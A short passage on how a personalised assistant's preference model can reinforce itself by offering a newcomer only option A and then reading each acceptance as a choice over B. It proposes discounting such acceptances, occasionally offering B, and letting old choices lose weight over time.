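Even harmless habits can become self-reinforcing. Suppose the preference model is 60 percent confident that a newcomer prefers A to B, so the assistant offers only A. The newcomer accepts A three times because it works. If the model counts each acceptance as a choice of A over B, its confidence rises to 99.9 percent, although the newcomer has never seen B. Accepting A when it is the only option should count for much less than choosing it over B, and the assistant should occasionally offer B. Older choices should also gradually lose weight, so that a beginner's first month doesn't determine the explanations they get two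 years later.
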